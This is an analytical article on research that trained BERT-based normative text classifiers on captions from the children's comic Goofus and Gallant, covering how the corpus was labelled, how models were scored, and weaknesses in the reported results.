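# Normative text classifiers trained on children's educational comics and stories

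## Norms, stories and the idea of a prior

A normative text classifier is a computer model that labels a written description of behaviour as conforming to or departing from what a society expects. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Kentucky trained such classifiers on *Goofus and Gallant*, an American comic strip that teaches children how to behave by contrasting a boy who acts badly with one who acts well. They hoped the classifiers could judge behaviour in quite different stories, and could then influence systems that write text or act in games.

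*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) turned the strip into labelled sentences, trained the classifier on half of them, and tested it on plot outlines for fiction writers and summaries of science fiction. A conference published a version under the same title in February 2020 with the first two names reversed (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2020), and later papers cite both. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) used the classifier to penalise GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, for continuations classified as non-normative. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used the classifier to influence which actions game-playing agents chose. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian,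 Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) presented the strip as a dataset in its own right, with pictures and labels for the social principle behind each act.

### What "normative" means here

These papers use "normative" for behaviour that fits a group's expectations, whereas philosophers usually use it for claims about what people ought to do. Frazier and colleagues define normative behaviour as conforming to "expected societal norms and contracts", and non-normative behaviour as deviating from them. This definition leaves open whether the group is right. The 2021 paper by Al Nahian and colleagues accordingly places the work within descriptive ethics, the study of what people in fact approve of, and limits it to whichever group holds the norms.

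A person can therefore break a norm without doing wrong. Someone who refuses to follow a cruel custom behaves non-normatively, and Peng and colleagues say explicitly that "non-normative" does not mean immoral. Norms also go out of date. Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 onwards because the conventions in the older ones had changed.

This fits a little awkwardly with "value alignment", the heading for the whole series. The papers define value alignment as the property of an agent that can only pursue goals and activities beneficial to humans. The 2021 paper calls its own aim, "normative alignment", a well-defined subset of value alignment. That is true only to the extent that a group's expectations are also good for people, which custom does not guarantee. But the narrower aim is more practical, because researchers can find out what a group expects by asking its members or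 looking at what they teach their children, and they have no comparable way to settle what benefits humanity.

Normativity also differs from toxicity and sentiment, two properties that text classifiers commonly detect. Toxicity means abusive or hateful language, which Peng and colleagues treat as a subset of the non-normative. Stealing a stranger's umbrella breaks a norm too, but a sentence that reports the theft need not contain any toxic language. Sentiment is the positive or negative feeling that a text conveys. A sentence can be sad but describe proper behaviour ("She told him gently that his dog had died"), or cheerful but describe rudeness ("he laughed with delight as he pushed to the front of the queue"). When Peng and colleagues ran a sentiment tool and the normative classifier over 600 sentences, the labels matched for only about 53% of them. Both sets of labels came from machines,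 so we cannot tell from this figure which was right, but it is a good reason not to use sentiment as a substitute for normativity.

### The trouble with demonstrations

Frazier and colleagues reject writing norms down as rules for a machine, for familiar reasons. An open world contains infinitely many undesirable outcomes, and an agent can obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Most researchers had therefore turned to systems that learn from people. In imitation learning, a person performs a task and the system learns to reproduce the behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers the goals that would explain the person's behaviour. In preference learning, people compare or rate what the system does, and it learns to favour what they prefer.

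All of these methods need a great deal of human effort, which is usually specific to one task. Frazier and colleagues add that lessons learned from demonstrations generalise poorly to other situations, and that an agent that learns while it operates may do harm until it has learned enough. Their most interesting complaint is that it is hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. A shopper who takes a carton of milk to the till and pays has demonstrated paying. She has also refrained from stealing, shoving the person in front and opening the carton in the aisle, but the recording doesn't show which of these she would never do and which merely did not occur to her.

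Norms that depend on past events pose a related difficulty. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports an argument by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz that inverse reinforcement learning cannot by itself recover norms with a complex structure in time, unless each state of the world includes enough of the agent's history. For example, whether taking a bicycle is acceptable depends on whether someone lent it to you earlier. The text classifier has the same problem because it judges a single sentence without the events that led up to it, a limitation that Frazier and colleagues acknowledge.

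### A prior learned from text

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, who both later co-authored the classifier work, proposed in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) that a system able to understand stories could learn a culture's tacit values. They turned stories into rewards for an agent learning by trial and error. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) gives the example of a robot sent to fetch a prescription quickly. The robot would find robbing the pharmacy the cheapest plan, but rewards drawn from stories would lead it to wait in line and pay.

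That system still needed people to write stories about the agent's specific task, so each new task would need new stories. In *Learning From Stories*, for example, Harrison and Riedl (2016) collected accounts of a bank robbery from paid online workers to train characters in a simulated bank robbery. Frazier and colleagues wanted to remove this dependence by training a model once on existing, general examples of good and bad conduct, then reusing it for different tasks.

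The papers use "prior" to mean a classifier trained in advance and then used to bias a system on a task for which nobody has supplied norm labels. This is looser than the statistical sense, in which a prior is what one believes before seeing the evidence in a particular case. Frazier and colleagues say that a strong prior might replace imitation learning, but think it more likely to make imitation learning easier. They tested neither possibility in 2019, when their experiments covered only classification.

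The 2021 paper illustrates the division of labour with a robot in a post office that earns a reward for each form it stamps. This environmental reward measures only the task, so the robot earns nothing for helping customers who need it along the way. A normative prior can supply a second signal that favours helping, even if the designer of the stamping task never considered manners. The same division answers an objection that *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach* raises against the 2016 proposal, that stories may lack the detail to describe sophisticated behaviour such as driving a car. A prior does not have to teach driving, but it must recognise what the driver is doing from a description, which becomes harder the more the new setting differs from the one it was trained on.

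### Why a children's comic

Stories are plentiful, but most are poor teaching material for a machine. Riedl (2016) explains in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that people leave out what they expect their listeners to know already. A news report about a bank robbery gives the details that set it apart from other robberies, so a system that learned from such reports would never learn what all bank robberies have in common. Stories worth telling are outliers almost by definition. A story may still imply a norm, since an event that surprises the characters hints at what they expected, but the system has to infer it.

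Children's stories spell out common knowledge that authors writing for adults would skip, because children do not yet share it. Riedl mentions books that prepare a child for a visit to the doctor or the first day of school. Frazier and colleagues build on this point, noting that writers for adults assume the reader knows the norms, while writers for children often set out to teach them.

The other obstacle was a lack of labels. Vice's *AI can learn values from reading* quotes Riedl as saying that researchers had no large corpus of moral and immoral behaviour, only stories full of good guys and bad guys. Counting whatever the hero does as normative and whatever the villain does as non-normative would mislabel some actions in fiction written for entertainment. Peng and colleagues note that many plots require the protagonist to use violence for a good end, and villains presumably behave well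 at times. In *Goofus and Gallant*, the character's name is a reliable label because the strip is written to contrast Gallant, who always acts properly, with Goofus, who never does, so nobody has to annotate the actions. The strip also supplies many labelled examples of what not to do, which demonstrations lack.

The 2025 paper by Al Nahian and colleagues compares the strip with other groups' larger collections. Text scraped from the internet carries the biases of the communities that wrote it, and crowdsourced text usually comes from people with no expertise in the subject. However, the strip has only 1,387 sentences, while Social Chemistry 101, a crowd-labelled corpus of everyday situations, has 292,000. The paper argues that the strip gives a stronger signal than a larger, noisier collection because each strip teaches one specific lesson. This is plausible, but experiments are needed to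 show how much a clean signal compensates for a narrow range of situations.

Riedl's premise also implies a weakness in the strip. If authors leave out what their readers know, authors for children leave out what children know. For example, a seven-year-old already knows not to set fire to a classmate, so a comic does not need to teach it. The strip covers conduct that American editors considered relevant to a child's life but not too obvious to teach. Frazier and colleagues accept the cultural limit and say that one could retrain the model on comparable material from another society, if someone found it.

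### Classifiers, pretraining and transfer

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The simplest way to build one is to show it labeled examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A model trained from scratch on fewer than 1,400 sentences would have to learn both English and social norms from those sentences.

The researchers therefore started from pretrained language models, chiefly BERT, which Google released in 2018. During pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words from the words on either side, using a very large body of ordinary text with no norm labels. It learns to represent a word differently depending on its context, which matters here because "he took the ball" can describe a theft or a turn in a game. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, in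 this case sentences from the strip. For each sentence, the fine-tuned model outputs two raw scores, called logits, one for "normative" and one for "non-normative", and a standard formula converts them into probabilities. Logits of 2 and −1, for example, give a 95% probability of "normative". Pretraining text is full of human judgements about conduct, so some of the classifier's correct answers may owe little to Goofus or Gallant.

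Transfer means applying a trained model to a different kind of material from the one it learned from. In zero-shot transfer, the classifier gets no further training. In few-shot transfer, it is first trained further on a modest number of labelled examples of the new material. ("Few-shot" now more often refers to examples placed in a language model's prompt, but in these papers the examples are used to update the model's weights.) Zero-shot transfer is the harder test, and it matters more for the idea of a prior because a prior is meant for tasks that have no labels.

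### How to score a classifier

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is the most natural measure, but it can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose that 75 of 100 sentences are normative and 25 are not. If "normative" is the positive label, the normative sentences that the classifier labels correctly are true positives (TP), and those it misses are false negatives (FN). The other sentences are true negatives (TN) if the classifier labels them correctly and false positives (FP) if it labels them normative. The table uses invented numbers to compare a classifier that always answers "normative" with one that gives different answers for different sentences.

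| Classifier | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "normative" | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tells some of them apart | 60 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of sentences labeled normative that are normative. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of normative sentences that the classifier labels correctly. The first classifier has perfect recall because it labels every sentence normative. Its accuracy of 75% is the majority-class baseline, the score obtained by always choosing the more common label. The second classifier's accuracy is no higher.

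The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, separates the two. It uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The MCC runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, through 0 for guessing, to 1, when every answer is right. For the second classifier, the numerator is 60 × 15 − 10 × 15 = 750 and the denominator is about 1,984, so the MCC is 0.38. For the first, both are zero, and the MCC is then zero by convention. The papers also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Here it ranks the wrong classifier higher, giving 0.86 to the one that labels every sentence "normative" and 0.83 to the one that can tell some of the sentences apart.

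## How the comic strip became labelled data

Each instalment of *Goofus and Gallant* shows the same situation in two panels, with Goofus on the left and Gallant on the right. According to Lambiek, an online encyclopedia of comics artists, a single sentence typically describes what each boy does. The strip still runs in *Highlights for Children*, whose readers are aged 6 to 12, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

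Garry Cleveland Myers, a child psychologist with a syndicated advice column for parents, created the strip, but the classifier papers give conflicting dates for it. Frazier and colleagues write that it has appeared in *Highlights* since 1940, which cannot be right, because Myers and his wife Caroline founded the magazine in 1946. The 2025 dataset paper dates the strip to 1946. Myers first published it in an older magazine, *Children's Activities*, under the title "The G-Twins". Mental Floss' *7 Engaging Facts About Goofus and Gallant* and Lambiek both date that debut to 1938, though Lambiek notes that some sources give 1940. Myers had to acquire the rights before he could use the strip in his own magazine. It first appeared there in 1948, according to Mental Floss, Lambiek and Ideastream, an Ohio public broadcaster that interviewed the magazine's staff. These errors don't affect the corpus,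 which begins in 1995.

### From panel to row

Highlights gave Frazier and colleagues permission to use selected strips, and later to release the dataset. The researchers took strips from 1995 to 2017, extracted the text from each panel and ignored the drawings. They replaced the names Goofus and Gallant with pronouns such as "he" or "they". Then they labelled every action by Gallant as positive and every action by Goofus as negative, which gave them 1,387 labelled sentences.

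In one typical pair, the boys report a phone call that came while their parents were out. The table shows the labelled data that the procedure produces from this pair.

| Panel | Caption | Text in the corpus | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "Someone called but I forgot their name," says Goofus. | "Someone called but I forgot their name," says he. | Non-normative |
| Right | "Someone called for you. I wrote down their name and number," says Gallant. | "Someone called for you. I wrote down their name and number," says he. | Normative |

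Removing the names is essential because a model could otherwise have got every answer right by looking for the word "Goofus", without learning anything about phone messages. Once the names are gone, nothing in either row shows that the two are a pair, and the classifier reads each one separately.

Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, added 819 of the drawings, each with its caption. They used only drawings from 2001 onwards because the older images were of lower quality. They also call the 1,387 items "texts", which is more accurate than "sentences" because some captions contain two sentences.

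If every caption from 2001 onwards has its picture in the dataset, the remaining 568 captions (1,387 − 819) date from 1995 to 2000, so 41% of the text comes from 6 of the 23 years. A monthly strip would have had about eight captioned panels per issue in those six years (568 / 72) and about four afterwards (819 / 204). The researchers chose this period to keep the norms recent, but on this estimate the corpus leans towards its oldest years.

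### What the pairing adds

The pairing supplies examples of what not to do and, just as usefully, holds the situation fixed. If most of the good behaviour in a corpus happened in libraries and most of the bad behaviour in playgrounds, a model could score well by learning that playgrounds are bad. When both boys take a phone call, the words "someone", "called" and "name" occur under both labels and so predict neither. The model has to rely on the difference between forgetting the name and writing it down.

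This protection is only partial. If Gallant says "please" far more often than Goofus does, a classifier can learn to rely on that word, and it might label a polite request for help with a burglary as normative. The pairing should at least keep the two labels close to equal in number, which puts the majority-class baseline at about 50%.

The strip's examples are also clear-cut. A speaker in Ideastream's report attributes part of its appeal to young children to "its lack of ambiguity" and calls it practice for harder moral decisions later. Clear cases make the labels reliable, but they leave the classifier with few borderline examples from which to learn the boundary between normative and non-normative behaviour.

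Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) partly checked the reliability of the labels, as reported in *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*. They showed crowd workers the pictures without saying which boy was which, and collected 900 annotations. They then discarded the 128 (about 14%) in which the workers' judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable did not match the strip's label, leaving 772. Some of the drawings may have been unclear, or the workers' norms may have differed from the editors'. The 1,387 captions were not filtered this way, so each keeps the label of its character.

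Separating the captions from the drawings also removes context. One of Goofus's lines is "I'm bored". The drawing presumably shows where he is and who has to listen to him. The words alone break no obvious norm, but the classifier has to learn them as an example of bad conduct.

### What two labels leave out

Most of what people do is neither good nor bad manners. There is nothing to praise or criticise in walking to the bus stop or opening a drawer, so the comic-strip corpus has no neutral class. A classifier trained on it must still label sentences about such actions normative or non-normative, without any examples to learn from. This is a problem when the classifier judges a game-playing agent, because much of what the agent does is move around and pick things up.

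The positive label covers ideal behaviour as well as ordinary decency, because Gallant behaves better than most children. Peng and colleagues describe him as behaving like an exemplary child, whereas the papers define normative behaviour as meeting society's expectations. A child who forgets to write down a caller's number has fallen short of Gallant's standard, but many parents would expect no more of a seven-year-old.

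The labels also don't record how bad an act is. Mental Floss reports that Goofus has thrown stones at birds and tortured a frog, and a strip like that would get the same label as the forgotten phone message. The classifier also produces scores, but training makes them reflect confidence in the label rather than the severity of the act. Pushing into a queue could therefore get a higher non-normative score than a complicated fraud.

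Some captions describe both a normative act and a non-normative one. In one example from the 2025 paper, a boy tells his father that he thinks he has broken his camera, and says he is sorry. Al Nahian and colleagues remark that breaking the camera is not normative, but that apologising when he could have hidden the damage is commendable. They report that their model has difficulty with such cases. The caption can have only one label, presumably Gallant's, since owning up looks like the lesson. A human reader can tell that the label applies to the apology, but the model has to learn this from other captions.

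### Whose norms these are

Frazier and colleagues say the model reflects Western values, and specifically American ones. Even "American" is a broad label for a strip produced by one magazine. It shows what the editors thought American children should learn, and not all Americans share their admiration for Gallant. Mental Floss quotes a lawyer who had grown up with the strip and wrote in to complain that "Gallant was a wussy".

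The editors' own standards have also changed. Julie Beck read decades of strips at the Library of Congress for a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, and the excerpt on Bunk, a history website, describes them as a record of how adults' expectations of children have changed. In the 1950s, for example, Goofus cried when he was hurt and Gallant held back his tears, but from 2000 onwards Gallant was the one who showed his feelings. A classifier trained on the early strips could have learned to label a boy's crying as bad behaviour. Other lessons have lasted. Jacobs (2023), in *Goofus and Gallant break the bad-good binary*, notes from Beck's article that Goofus still makes a mess and Gallant still cleans up.

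The audience shapes the content as much as the country does. Al Nahian and colleagues' 2021 paper on game-playing agents uses "He finished his chores before playing" as a sample sentence. As far as the labels in the 2022 paper can show, the strip is mostly about manners and getting along with people. Annotators named the social principle at stake in each of the 772 panels that passed the check. Friendliness accounts for 130 of them (17%), respect for 106 (14%), cleanliness for 85 (11%) and politeness for 61 (8%). Obeying the law accounts for only 38 (5%). Obedience to parents has no category of its own and may have been counted under respect. The researchers gave the annotators a list of sample principles that included honesty and non-violence, but neither became a separate category.

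The remedy that Frazier and colleagues suggest is to retrain on a labelled dataset from another society, which is not possible for a system with one set of norms written into its code. Such a dataset is hard to find. Many societies have moral tales for children, but few are likely to have published two fixed characters, one always right and one always wrong, every month for decades. Aesop's fables, which Frazier and colleagues mention as stories that teach norms, usually have a moral at the end but no labels on individual sentences. Researchers could instead ask people in another country to relabel the American captions, but they would have to pay for the annotation that the strip was supposed to make unnecessary, and the situations would still be American.

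Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can also be misused. Someone who swapped the positive and negative labels would get a classifier that favours Goofus, which could push a text generator towards trolling or a robot towards harmful actions. The swap needs no new data and very little skill, and reversing the outputs of a finished classifier would have the same effect. They argue that further demonstrations of good behaviour could correct a system biased in this way before its training finishes. That would help an honest developer who had picked up a corrupted model by accident, but the person they describe is unscrupulous and controls the training, so he seems to have little reason to supply the demonstrations. Any labels that separate good conduct from bad can be reversed, so this weakness is not specific to this corpus.

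### A small corpus among large ones

The 2025 paper sets the strip beside several larger collections of everyday norms. The sizes below are the ones it reports.

| Collection | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| *Goofus and Gallant* | 1,387 captions | A children's magazine |
| Moral Stories | 12,000 seven-sentence stories | Crowd workers |
| Scruples | 32,000 anecdotes | A forum on Reddit, a discussion website |
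| Social Chemistry 101 | 292,000 situations | Everyday situations with crowd-supplied labels |

Social Chemistry 101 is about 210 times the size of the strip. Al Nahian and colleagues also discuss Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgements on a combination of such collections. They object that its data may be biased and inappropriate because it came from online forums such as Reddit. This objection is too sweeping, since they also say that Delphi's data included Moral Stories, which crowd workers wrote for the purpose.

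The claim that the strip's clearer signal may offset its small size is plausible, because a model needs fewer examples when it doesn't have to average out labelling errors. But careful labelling cannot make up for situations missing from the corpus. Each lesson appears at least twice, once for each boy, so the 1,387 captions cover at most about 690 situations. That may be enough for sharing toys and behaving at the dinner table, but it leaves out most of adult life. The classifier's correct judgements about a crooked contract or a military coup must come largely from what its underlying language model learned in pretraining.

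A direct test would train the same model separately on 1,387 items from each collection, then test each version on text from none of them. The experiments in the 2025 paper use only the strip for training and testing. They can show that a model is able to learn the strip's labels, but they don't compare this with what it would have learned from an equal amount of Reddit text.

The comparison with Reddit also depends on what one wants to measure. The papers' stated aim is to describe what a society expects. Reddit is a skewed sample of that society, but it includes thousands of people judging one another. The strip gives a small editorial staff's view of how children ought to behave. Its labels are consistent partly because so few people are behind them, which makes the strip easier to learn from but weaker evidence of what Americans in general expect.

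New strips will not close the gap in size. At the recent rate of about four panels a month, the issues from 2018 to 2026 would add roughly 430 captions, bringing the total to just over 1,800.

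## Training the classifier and testing it on unseen strips

Frazier and colleagues trained four kinds of model on half of the captions and tested them on the other half, about 693 unseen captions. The best model, a fine-tuned BERT, matched the strip's own label 90.8% of the time. That is a high score for so little training data, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned norms if other features of the captions also predict the label.

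### One sentence through BERT

The 2021 paper by Al Nahian and colleagues gives the sample sentence "He finished his chores before playing". A program called a tokenizer splits this sentence into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 common words and fragments of rarer ones. The tokenizer also adds a special classification token at the front, which doesn't stand for any word.

BERT then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smaller of the two models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT*, each vector has 768 numbers. A vector starts out encoding both the token and its position. Position matters because word order can change the meaning, as in "He finished his chores before playing" and "He finished playing before his chores."

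The vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every vector with information from the others, weighting some more heavily than others. After the last layer, the vector for "playing" can reflect that the chores came first. The classification token has no meaning of its own, so its final vector can serve as a summary of the whole sentence.

A linear layer turns this summary into the two logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, with one set of weights for "normative" and another for "non-normative". The larger logit decides the label. The probability depends only on the gap between them:

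P(normative) = 1 / (1 + e^−(L_norm − L_non))

Logits of 2 and −1 therefore give the same 95% as logits of 5 and 2.

Pretraining supplies all the weights except the linear layer's 1,536 (2 × 768), which start at random values. During fine-tuning, each caption produces a loss equal to −ln P(correct label). The loss is 0.05 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 95%, and 3.0 if the probability is 5%. The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The smaller BERT has about 110 million weights, so the model's representation of the sentence changes along with the linear layer.

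Frazier and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to 0.00004, within the range that Devlin and colleagues tried. Performance peaked after six epochs, or passes through the training data, by which point the model had processed about 4,160 captions, counting repeats. Frazier and colleagues don't mention a separate validation set for choosing the number of epochs. If they chose it using the test scores, 90.8% slightly overstates the model's performance on unseen strips.

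### The other three models

The BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) processes a sentence word by word in both directions, keeping a memory of the words it has processed. It starts from pretrained word vectors that are the same in every context, so it can distinguish between senses of a word only through its memory of the neighbouring words. The DPCNN (deep pyramid convolutional neural network) detects patterns in short stretches of text and combines them over 15 layers. Other researchers had designed it for sentiment classification, but Frazier and colleagues retrained it on the strip, so its score here doesn't measure sentiment.

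*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) is much closer to BERT. BERT's pretraining predicts each hidden word separately, so if it hides both words of "thank you", it cannot use one to help predict the other. It also marks the gaps with an artificial symbol that never appears in the sentences the model later classifies. XLNet avoids both problems by predicting words one at a time in a random order. The words keep their places in the sentence, but the model might predict "you" first and then use it to predict "thank". Over many such orders, it learns to use context from both sides.

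The table gives the 2019 results. "Untrained" means that the model had no training on the strip.

| Judge | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 0.818 |
| XLNet, fine-tuned | 84.6% | 0.702 |
| 20 human participants | 81.8% | 0.277 |
| DPCNN | 75.4% | 0.538 |
| BiLSTM | 68.7% | 0.417 |
| BERT, untrained | 61.4% | 0.267 |
| XLNet, untrained | 60.6% | 0.214 |

BERT's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 51% of the test captions were normative, so always choosing the more common label would have been about 51% accurate. BERT's accuracy was 90.8%, which is 15.4 percentage points higher than the DPCNN's 75.4%. The paper reports this as a "21.33% accuracy improvement", but the relative gain calculated from its table is 20.4% (90.8 / 75.4 = 1.204).

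Yang and colleagues report that XLNet outperformed BERT on 20 tasks, often by a large margin, but here it scored six points lower. That gap is about 43 captions, too many for the choice of test captions alone to account for. Variation between training runs may explain it. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning their larger model on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so they ran it several times from different random starts and kept the best version. Frazier and colleagues give one score per model and don't report how scores varied across runs, so it isn't clear that BERT is generally the better choice for this task.

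### Why the untrained models are a weak comparison

Frazier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "drastically improves" performance, which rose from 61.4% to 90.8%. However, BERT-Base, the version that scored 61.4%, had a final layer that had not been trained on the task. That layer's weights were presumably still random, so it was arbitrary which of the two outputs counted as "normative". Reversing the sign of every weight in the layer would turn 61.4% into 38.6% without changing anything BERT had learned about English.

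The 29-point gap therefore combines what BERT learned from the strip with the benefit of having a working output layer. A fairer baseline would keep the pretrained weights fixed and train only the final layer on the captions. This would show how well pretraining had already separated good behaviour from bad. It could still underestimate BERT, because Devlin and colleagues warn that the classification token's vector isn't a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Averaging the vectors of all the words might work better. The papers report neither test, so they don't show how much of the classifier's skill came from the strip.

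### What the human score means

The 20 participants' answers matched the strip's 81.8% of the time, nine percentage points less than BERT's. BERT's higher score doesn't show that it judges manners better, because the correct answer was whatever the magazine's editors had intended, and BERT had trained on almost 700 examples of their decisions. The paper doesn't mention giving the participants any examples.

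The human MCC of 0.277 must be wrong, or at least calculated differently from the others. It would put the participants level with the untrained BERT, despite an accuracy 20 points higher. Their accuracy, precision (0.925) and recall (0.768) are enough to reconstruct what happened in a typical 1,000 judgements:

| | Judged normative | Judged non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Gallant's captions | 475 | 143 |
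| Goofus's captions | 39 | 343 |

MCC = (475 × 343 − 39 × 143) / √(514 × 618 × 382 × 486) ≈ 0.65

If the researchers calculated an MCC for each participant and averaged them, a few participants with small or unbalanced sets of captions could have lowered the figure. The figure could also be a misprint, though the 2020 conference version repeats it. Going by the reconstructed figure of 0.65, people did better than the DPCNN and slightly worse than XLNet.

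The reconstruction also implies that 62% of the captions participants judged were Gallant's, compared with 51% of those in BERT's test set. Participants evidently judged a different mix of captions, so even the nine-point gap isn't a like-for-like comparison.

Most of the human errors were on Gallant's captions. Participants judged 23% of these non-normative, but judged only 10% of Goofus's captions normative. The wording of the task may explain this. As in the labelling of the other stories, participants were told to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, so they may have marked unusually good behaviour as non-normative, such as a seven-year-old volunteering to wash the dishes. Missing context probably contributed too, since the crowd workers who saw the drawings in the 2022 study agreed with the strip's labels slightly more often.

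### The 2025 results

In their 2025 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger share of the captions for training (832, leaving 555 for testing). BERT classified 522 of the test captions correctly (94.05%), with an MCC of 0.88. DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, got two fewer right. The improvement over the 2019 results may be due to having about 20% more training captions.

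The researchers also trained models on the 819 captions that had drawings. For the images they used a Vision Transformer, which splits a picture into patches and processes them much as BERT processes tokens. A classification layer then turns the transformer's summary vector into a label. The combined model maps the summary vectors of the drawing and the caption into a common space and classifies them together.

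The paper lists 164 test items for these experiments, but its percentages fit a total of 155, not 164, with 91 normative items. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages using 155 and 91.

| Input | Model | Correct out of 155 | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always "normative" | 91 | 58.7% | 0 |
| Drawing | Custom final layers | 109 | 70.3% | 0.41 |
| Drawing | Standard classifier | 112 | 72.3% | 0.42 |
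| Caption | Custom final layers | 110 | 71.0% | 0.41 |
| Caption | Standard classifier | 113 | 72.9% | 0.44 |
| Both | Combined model | 119 | 76.8% | 0.53 |

Al Nahian and colleagues write that combining the two inputs "significantly improves" the predictions, but they report no statistical test. The combined model got six more items right than the best caption-only model. Whether chance could explain that gain depends on how many answers changed. If the combined model corrected six errors and made no new ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.03). If it corrected 16 and introduced 10, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time.

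They also suggest that the standard text classifier beat the custom one because its classification layer had already been pretrained, but in the design Devlin and colleagues describe, that layer is new for each task. The difference is only three captions, so it may not need an explanation.

The drawings might help a model recognise Goofus by his appearance rather than his behaviour, for example if the artist gives him messier hair. The captions no longer name the boys, but the paper doesn't describe any attempt to disguise them in the drawings. The modest score suggests that telling them apart by appearance wasn't easy, perhaps because they look alike or because 655 training drawings are too few.

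### The fall from 94% to 73%

BERT scored 94% on the full set of captions but only 73% on the captions with drawings, and the paper does not discuss the difference. A shortage of training data cannot explain much of it, because the experiment with drawings had 655 training captions, and about 693 had been enough to reach 90.8% in 2019.

The illustrated captions all date from 2001 or later and might be harder, perhaps because the newer strips tell more of the story through the drawings. This could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it. About 41% of the full corpus predates 2001. If the full test set had the same mix, and BERT got every older caption right but only 72.9% of the newer ones, its overall score would be 0.41 × 100 + 0.59 × 72.9, or about 84%. It scored 94%, so it must have done much better on the newer captions than the model trained only on them, even though its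 training set probably contained fewer of them (about 490).

The training settings could have differed, but the 2025 paper doesn't give them. If the text model was undertrained, the benefit of the drawings would also be in doubt, because they could add much less to a caption-only model that scored 90%. Running the full-corpus model on the 155 illustrated test captions, excluding any it had trained on, would help to separate these explanations. Until someone does this, the 94% is best treated as the result of one favourable experiment.

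### Is it just sentiment?

To check whether the classifier had only learned to tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones, Al Nahian and colleagues ran a ready-made sentiment model on the captions and treated positive sentiment as normative. The model, a DistilBERT fine-tuned on sentiment-labeled sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, scored 62.5%, with an MCC of 0.26. A DistilBERT fine-tuned on the strip scored 93.7%, so the difference comes from the training examples rather than the architecture.

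Sentiment carries some information about the label, since 62.5% is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. But the sentiment model classified only 52% of Gallant's captions as positive. The captions describe many good deeds, such as writing down a phone number, in neutral language. The model may also have performed poorly because the Treebank's sentences come from film reviews, which read very differently from a children's comic. People's ratings of how positive each caption sounds would make a better test.

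Peng and colleagues found that normative and sentiment labels matched 53% of the time, but they measured this on other text: 300 sentences from science fiction plot summaries and 300 generated by GPT-2. The sentiment labels came from SentiWordNet, a dictionary that scores words for positive and negative feeling. That is a crude way to judge a whole sentence, so some of the disagreement must come from errors in the sentiment labels. Still, if the classifier mainly detected sentiment, the agreement should have been well above the 50% that two unrelated, evenly divided sets of labels would produce.

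### Cues in the writing

Even with sentiment ruled out, the classifier could be using other shortcuts. All the captions come from the same magazine, whose writers may have habits that distinguish the two boys. In the phone-message strip, Gallant's speech has 11 words and Goofus's has seven. If Gallant usually says more, a model could gain accuracy by favouring longer captions.

The DPCNN's score suggests that many captions can be classified from patterns of wording. It had far less general knowledge of English than BERT, yet it reached 75.4% after training on fewer than 700 captions. Some of those patterns are legitimate evidence, since "shares" and "grabs" describe different conduct. A model given only the length, punctuation and common function words of each caption would better show how much the label can be predicted from the writers' style. The papers report no such test. Another check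 would be to rewrite Goofus's behaviour in the style of Gallant's captions and see whether the label changed.

The papers don't report whether the researchers always kept both panels of a strip in the same half of the data. If the 2019 split was random by caption, about half of the test captions had a partner in the training set. The model might then have been trained on Goofus forgetting the caller's name and tested on Gallant writing it down.

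This seems to have happened in the illustrated experiment. A test set made of complete strips would contain equal numbers of panels for each boy, but the derived counts are 91 for Gallant and 64 for Goofus. At least 27 of Gallant's panels therefore had no partner in the test set. Some of those partners may have been missing from the dataset, but the rest would have been in the training data. The 555 captions in the text-only test were split 278 to 277, which would fit either complete strips or deliberate balancing of the labels.

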